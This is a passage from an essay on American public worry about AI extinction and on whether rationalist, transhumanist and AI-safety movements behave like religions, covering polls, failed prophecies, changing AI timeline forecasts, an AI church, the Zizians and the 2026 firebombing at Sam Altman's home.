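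Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most of the 2,051 adults it polled worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried about what other people would do with it. In October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

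None of these polls shows how much the resignation changed opinion, because nobody had asked the same questions the week before. A Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent of Americans thought in mid-September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, chance alone could produce a three-point difference. Although 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, the story seems to have changed the general view of AI very little, at least in its first two weeks.

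### Telling the news apart from everything else

Newspapers can frighten people by reporting alarming facts as well as by exaggerating. The September stories contained real information. Hubinger's estimate added little to what was known about the machines, since it was no higher than those Geoffrey Hinton had given for years. But a serving employee had confirmed it in public, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then said that development should slow down, even though they would lose money from a slowdown. That gave readers a sensible reason to worry more, whatever the headline writers' motives.

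Ordinary experience matters too, since people notice their electricity bills without reading the news. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before talk of extinction entered the mainstream. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Worry about work may make people more worried about AI in general, including the chance that it kills everyone. Or perhaps gloomy people expect the worst on every question.

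Using AI doesn't seem to have calmed people down. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to about a third, while concern about AI stayed the same. Familiarity may reassure some people and alarm others. Employed respondents in the CBS poll were more likely to think that AI would make their work easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

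The companies' promises haven't won most people over either. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Forty-two percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. People on lower incomes worried more about what AI would do. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that they already feel the system isn't working for them, and see AI as one more thing that makes life less stable. If so, some of the worry would exist without any stories about extinction.

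Politics may now have more influence than news coverage on who worries. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives. In a late September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

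Conservatives didn't become more worried, even though right-wing outlets mentioned extinction most often up to 2024. If extinction stories frightened whoever read them, worry should have risen on both sides, and perhaps more among conservatives. People may be taking their view of the danger from politicians they already trust, such as President Trump, who wants America to win the AI race, or Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence. The divide is less clear in some polls. CBS found that opinions didn't closely follow party, and in Politico's poll 17 percent on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

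## Do the movements around superintelligence behave like religions?

Unlike most people reached by opinion polls, rationalists, transhumanists and AI safety campaigners belong to movements, so their conduct can be evidence as well as their opinions. Sociologists of religion look at how a group gathers, what it does when a predicted date passes, whether it worships anything, and how its members split and sometimes turn violent. In surveys, most people in these movements report no religion, but they might still do many of the things that religious groups do.

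### A conference and a web forum

Beth Singler is a British anthropologist who studies AI and religion. At a meeting of scholars on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford in April 2018, she presented fieldwork on a transhumanist conference in Britain and the web forum LessWrong.

The conference took place in March 2016, and about 60 people came on the busier day, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. The organiser, a society founded by undergraduates, wanted to find one ethical rule that could guide every other decision. A speaker whom Singler calls E told the audience that they had a duty to phase out suffering and that technology could make people happier from birth. When someone raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that a drug keeps docile, E answered that low moods go with defeat and submission, so happier citizens would be more active. He urged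 the young academics not to "just be writing articles in journals".

Singler calls this outlook "existential hope", the belief that technology can remake human minds and bodies and that this will be progress for everyone. She argues that anxiety underlies it, because people who long for a life without suffering or death are unhappy with the one they have. She also sees in it the purified bodies and perfect world that Geraci describes in ancient apocalypses.

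But the event looked much like any student conference. Four speakers at a time sat behind a long table, and the organisers made tea with a kettle on the floor. Singler told some members that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

Singler mostly read LessWrong without posting, and found "existential despair" there, the expectation that machines will dominate people or wipe them out. Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, an imagined superintelligence that punishes everyone who failed to help create it. When a member posted the idea in 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and he banned discussion of it. The ban helped make the Basilisk famous. In 2018 a Twitter user wrote that if an AI was going to torture the next generation in this way, they would choose not to have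 children. Some forum members said the idea reminded them of Sunday school. People elsewhere suspected it was a scheme to raise money for AI research, which Singler compares to the medieval sale of indulgences.

Singler's explanation of the fear owes little to Christianity. The anthropologist Mary Douglas described dirt as "matter out of place", and Singler proposes that AI frightens people because it looks like "mind out of place". People became anxious in the same way in October 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, and probably few of them were thinking of the Book of Revelation.

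The clearest religious practice Singler describes is in effective altruism, whose members can pledge at least ten percent of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to whichever organisations do the most good. She calls this a form of secular tithing. Ten percent is far more than a political party or a trade union usually asks for. But people can adopt a religious practice without adopting the religion. Jacqui Frost's *Atheist Churches and AI Utopias* describes her three years of research on the Sunday Assembly, a network of "atheist churches" whose members deliberately borrow religious forms to express their faith in science.

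Singler studied one conference and one forum, so her work can't show how common these patterns are. She also didn't compare the transhumanists with a student political society, where she might well have heard a similar call to action.

### When a predicted date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of failed prophecy. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

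The theory concerns people who have given up a great deal for a belief and have friends who share it. When events contradict the belief, they feel a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. Admitting the mistake would end the discomfort, but that is painful after such sacrifices. So they explain the failure away and try to win converts, because every new believer makes the belief seem more likely. According to the book, Martin's followers did this. Early on December 21 she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers, who had avoided reporters, rushed to tell the press.

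Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and a leading follower of Martin, had written to editors and publishers, and a magazine printed his first letter. He had also told some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved. When the flood did not come, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

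The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken, one of the psychologists, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead's reply, which is the best evidence for the theory, described how much he had sacrificed and included the words "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message explaining the failure only after that.

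Later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses mostly found that a failed prophecy reduced conviction or recruitment. Kelly adds that scholars who think religious movements usually survive such failures have mainly studied the survivors, because groups that collapsed decades ago are hard to find.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief (*Alarm Bells Went Off*) that Kelly's focus on recruitment was narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and Martin, as "Sister Thedra", later claimed to channel Jesus and extraterrestrials. She gave up the prophecy but kept the worldview behind it, suggesting that the promised ascent might have been spiritual and later conceding that nobody can predict exact dates.

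Kelly's findings make recruitment a poor test of whether the AI movements behave like religions. Campaigners against superintelligence already recruit as hard as they can, so continuing to recruit after a failed forecast wouldn't show cognitive dissonance. A better test is whether they explain a changed forecast with evidence that other people can check.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil has kept the same predicted dates for decades. In 1999 he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said of his 2045 date for the Singularity, "I'm sticking with that prediction." He cited a graph showing that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially since 1939. Unlike Dorothy Martin, he relies on evidence that anyone can check.

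His treatment of the 2029 date is odder. He said that it "probably will happen sooner than that" but saw no reason to change the prediction. A forecaster who thought so would normally move the date.

Kurzweil also scores himself generously. He told the podcast network TWiT that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 had come true within a year of their date. Outside assessors found them roughly evenly divided between right and wrong. Later, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019 and judged about half false, another 15 percent weakly false, and about a quarter true or weakly true. Some of his defenders say he gets the events right but expects them about ten years too early.

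Kurzweil's main forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has held up better than his smaller ones. In 1999 most experts thought that date absurdly early, and some well-informed people now think it too late, so he has had little reason to give it up. His forecast about death is less secure. In Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, he predicts that by around 2032 medicine will add a year of life for every year that passes. He is 78 and might live just long enough to benefit, so he has a stronger personal reason to believe this forecast than any of his others.

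### Forecasts that move

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 34 volunteers, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group has since published revisions to its forecasts. The table shows how Kokotajlo's estimate has changed for the date by which AI has an even chance of matching top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the estimates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

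| Date of forecast | Even chance by | Years away | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 52 | None listed |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | None listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4½ | None listed, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3½ | Colleagues' argument about the gap between test scores and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4½ | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
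| November 2025 | 2030 | 4½ | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 | AI improved at programming faster than expected |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 1 | Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |

The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. Honest revisions shouldn't all go in one direction, because a forecaster who expects to push the date back next year ought to push it back now. Kokotajlo's date also hasn't stayed a fixed distance ahead, as it would have if he always believed the end was a few years off.

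Newspapers made his retreat in 2025 look bigger than it was. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The articles compared 2027, the most likely year in the original forecast, with the new date for an even chance. But the original date for an even chance was 2028.

Some reasons for changing a forecast are better than others. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. People often join religions in the same way, through friends. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately adjusted for this influence because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model, and to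 2035 that November.

Better data drove the changes in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the length of programming tasks AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, had kept growing fast with new models. The group also compared events with its own scenario and found them moving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. It gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated research was near, while noting that many other researchers disagreed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published that August, the group admitted that METR's measure had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast and added two more measures: the speedup that AI gives programmers and company revenue.

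The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of such a large speedup so soon below 4 percent, even in its most aggressive forecast. The group wrote that its model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, but couldn't settle on one.

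Admitting a mistake and asking for corrections is good practice, but the evidence has gaps. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report because they could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a later OpenAI study with richer data that found only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's own models were progressing on a similar measure. The next revision from Lifland and Kokotajlo will show whether they give that finding as much weight as they gave METR's.

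The people involved also know one another well, so alarm can spread quickly among them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and a report author turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the evidence taken at face value implies "extreme superintelligence within a year", is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people within six months.

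But its members also criticise one another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also says others should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing the speedup all along.

Kokotajlo does not seem to take the comfort in doom that Russell Johnson described, either. He wrote of his new forecast, "I am scared, sad, and angry."

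### Churches for a machine

Worshipping AI is much rarer than making forecasts about it. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. According to its tax papers, its purpose was the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski reasoned that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times cleverer than the cleverest person. He expected such a machine to take charge, and wanted people to earn its goodwill beforehand.

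This meets even Tylor's old definition of religion fairly well, if a program counts as a spiritual being. But the church never became a movement. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. He revived it in 2023. He told Bloomberg that a couple of thousand people were involved, but that figure didn't refer to attendance.

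Other organisations call themselves a church or a faith but do not worship a computer. Two that Frost planned to study are the Church of Perpetual Life, which holds services in Florida for people who hope to live indefinitely, and Terasem Faith, whose followers hope that technology will preserve their minds. Reliable membership figures are hard to find, but these groups are much smaller than the movements that have no church.

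Most people who fear superintelligence would think Levandowski's plan terrible, because they want to prevent or control the machine and his church was preparing to hand over power to it. The comparison with religious worship therefore fits a few hopeful people and hardly any frightened ones.

### Splits among former allies

Religious movements often divide over doctrine, and so do the movements around superintelligence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety. Some safety advocates now see Anthropic as part of the danger.

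Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a parody of effective altruism. On an early website, its supporters wrote, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", and promised to speed up AI "to preserve the light of technocapital". They answer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it down" with "let it rip".

Many people on opposing sides of this dispute socialize with each other, which rival believers usually don't do. That counts against Torres's view of it as a quarrel within one faith. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service of regularly going to parties where about half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Brennan's friends disagree about whether someone should work at Anthropic, as environmentalists disagree about whether to take a job at an oil company and reform it from inside.

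### The Zizians

The group that most resembles a violent sect broke away from the rationalists. Ziz LaSota, a computer programmer, moved to the San Francisco area hoping to help make AI safe, then fell out with the rationalist organisations there. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and police arrested them. Her followers, whom outsiders call Zizians, combined strict veganism with her theory that the two halves of a brain can have different personalities.

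Reporting by the Associated Press links the group to six deaths. Prosecutors say tenants from the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, in November 2022, and he shot one of them dead. Around New Year, somebody killed the parents of another member at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack, and prosecutors charged a man with ties to the group. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland that February, initially on charges of trespassing and obstruction.

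LaSota's group had a charismatic leader, a secret doctrine and a bitter break with its parent community, all familiar from the history of sects. But none of the people who died was building AI, and the known disputes were over rent, a trial and a traffic stop, so the deaths are poor evidence that fear of superintelligence makes people violent. Rationalists had published warnings about the group before the killings of 2025.

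### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The April 2026 attack was much more closely connected to AI. Before sunrise, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to "kill everyone inside". Prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder.

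He had no criminal record, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. He had been deeply worried that AI would cause human extinction. He had mused about violence against technology leaders in an online chat group opposed to AI. In a podcast interview that January, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence.

The same day, Marc Andreessen posted that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and included a photograph of Charles Manson. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and partly blamed the accelerationists.

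Manson is a bad comparison because a jury convicted him of murders he had told his followers to commit, while Yudkowsky campaigns for laws and treaties. The legal charge is weak too, since under a 1969 Supreme Court ruling American governments can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking.

Andreessen's moral charge is harder to dismiss, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone on Earth could conclude that killing them is self-defence. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion on practical as well as moral grounds. If Altman died, other companies and countries would keep building the machine, so by the campaigners' own reasoning violence would achieve nothing, and it would discredit the laws that might help. A disturbed young man may not follow the argument that far, which is a reason for people who give such warnings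 to repeat the case against violence often.

### Zeal in secular politics

Political movements do most of these things as well. The Weather Underground broke away from Students for a Democratic Society, the main left-wing student movement in America, in 1969, and three of its members died the next year when a bomb they were making exploded in New York. The Red Army Faction, which grew out of student protest in West Germany, killed more than 30 people. Political movements also have apostates, such as the six writers once drawn to communism who described their disillusionment in *The God That Failed* in 1949.

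That title fits Löwith's view of Marxism, and under a broad functional definition both communism and the AI movements are religions. But a definition that broad doesn't distinguish them from other strongly held causes, and Andreessen could hardly use the label against Yudkowsky without also applying it to many political parties.

Fear of technology has led to killings before without a religion behind them. Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs that he mailed or planted between 1978 and 1995 because he wanted to bring down industrial society. He was an atheist who lived alone in a cabin in Montana and belonged to no movement. His manifesto predicted that people would come to depend so heavily on machines that they would have to accept all the machines' decisions, and Kurzweil quoted the passage at length in 1999.
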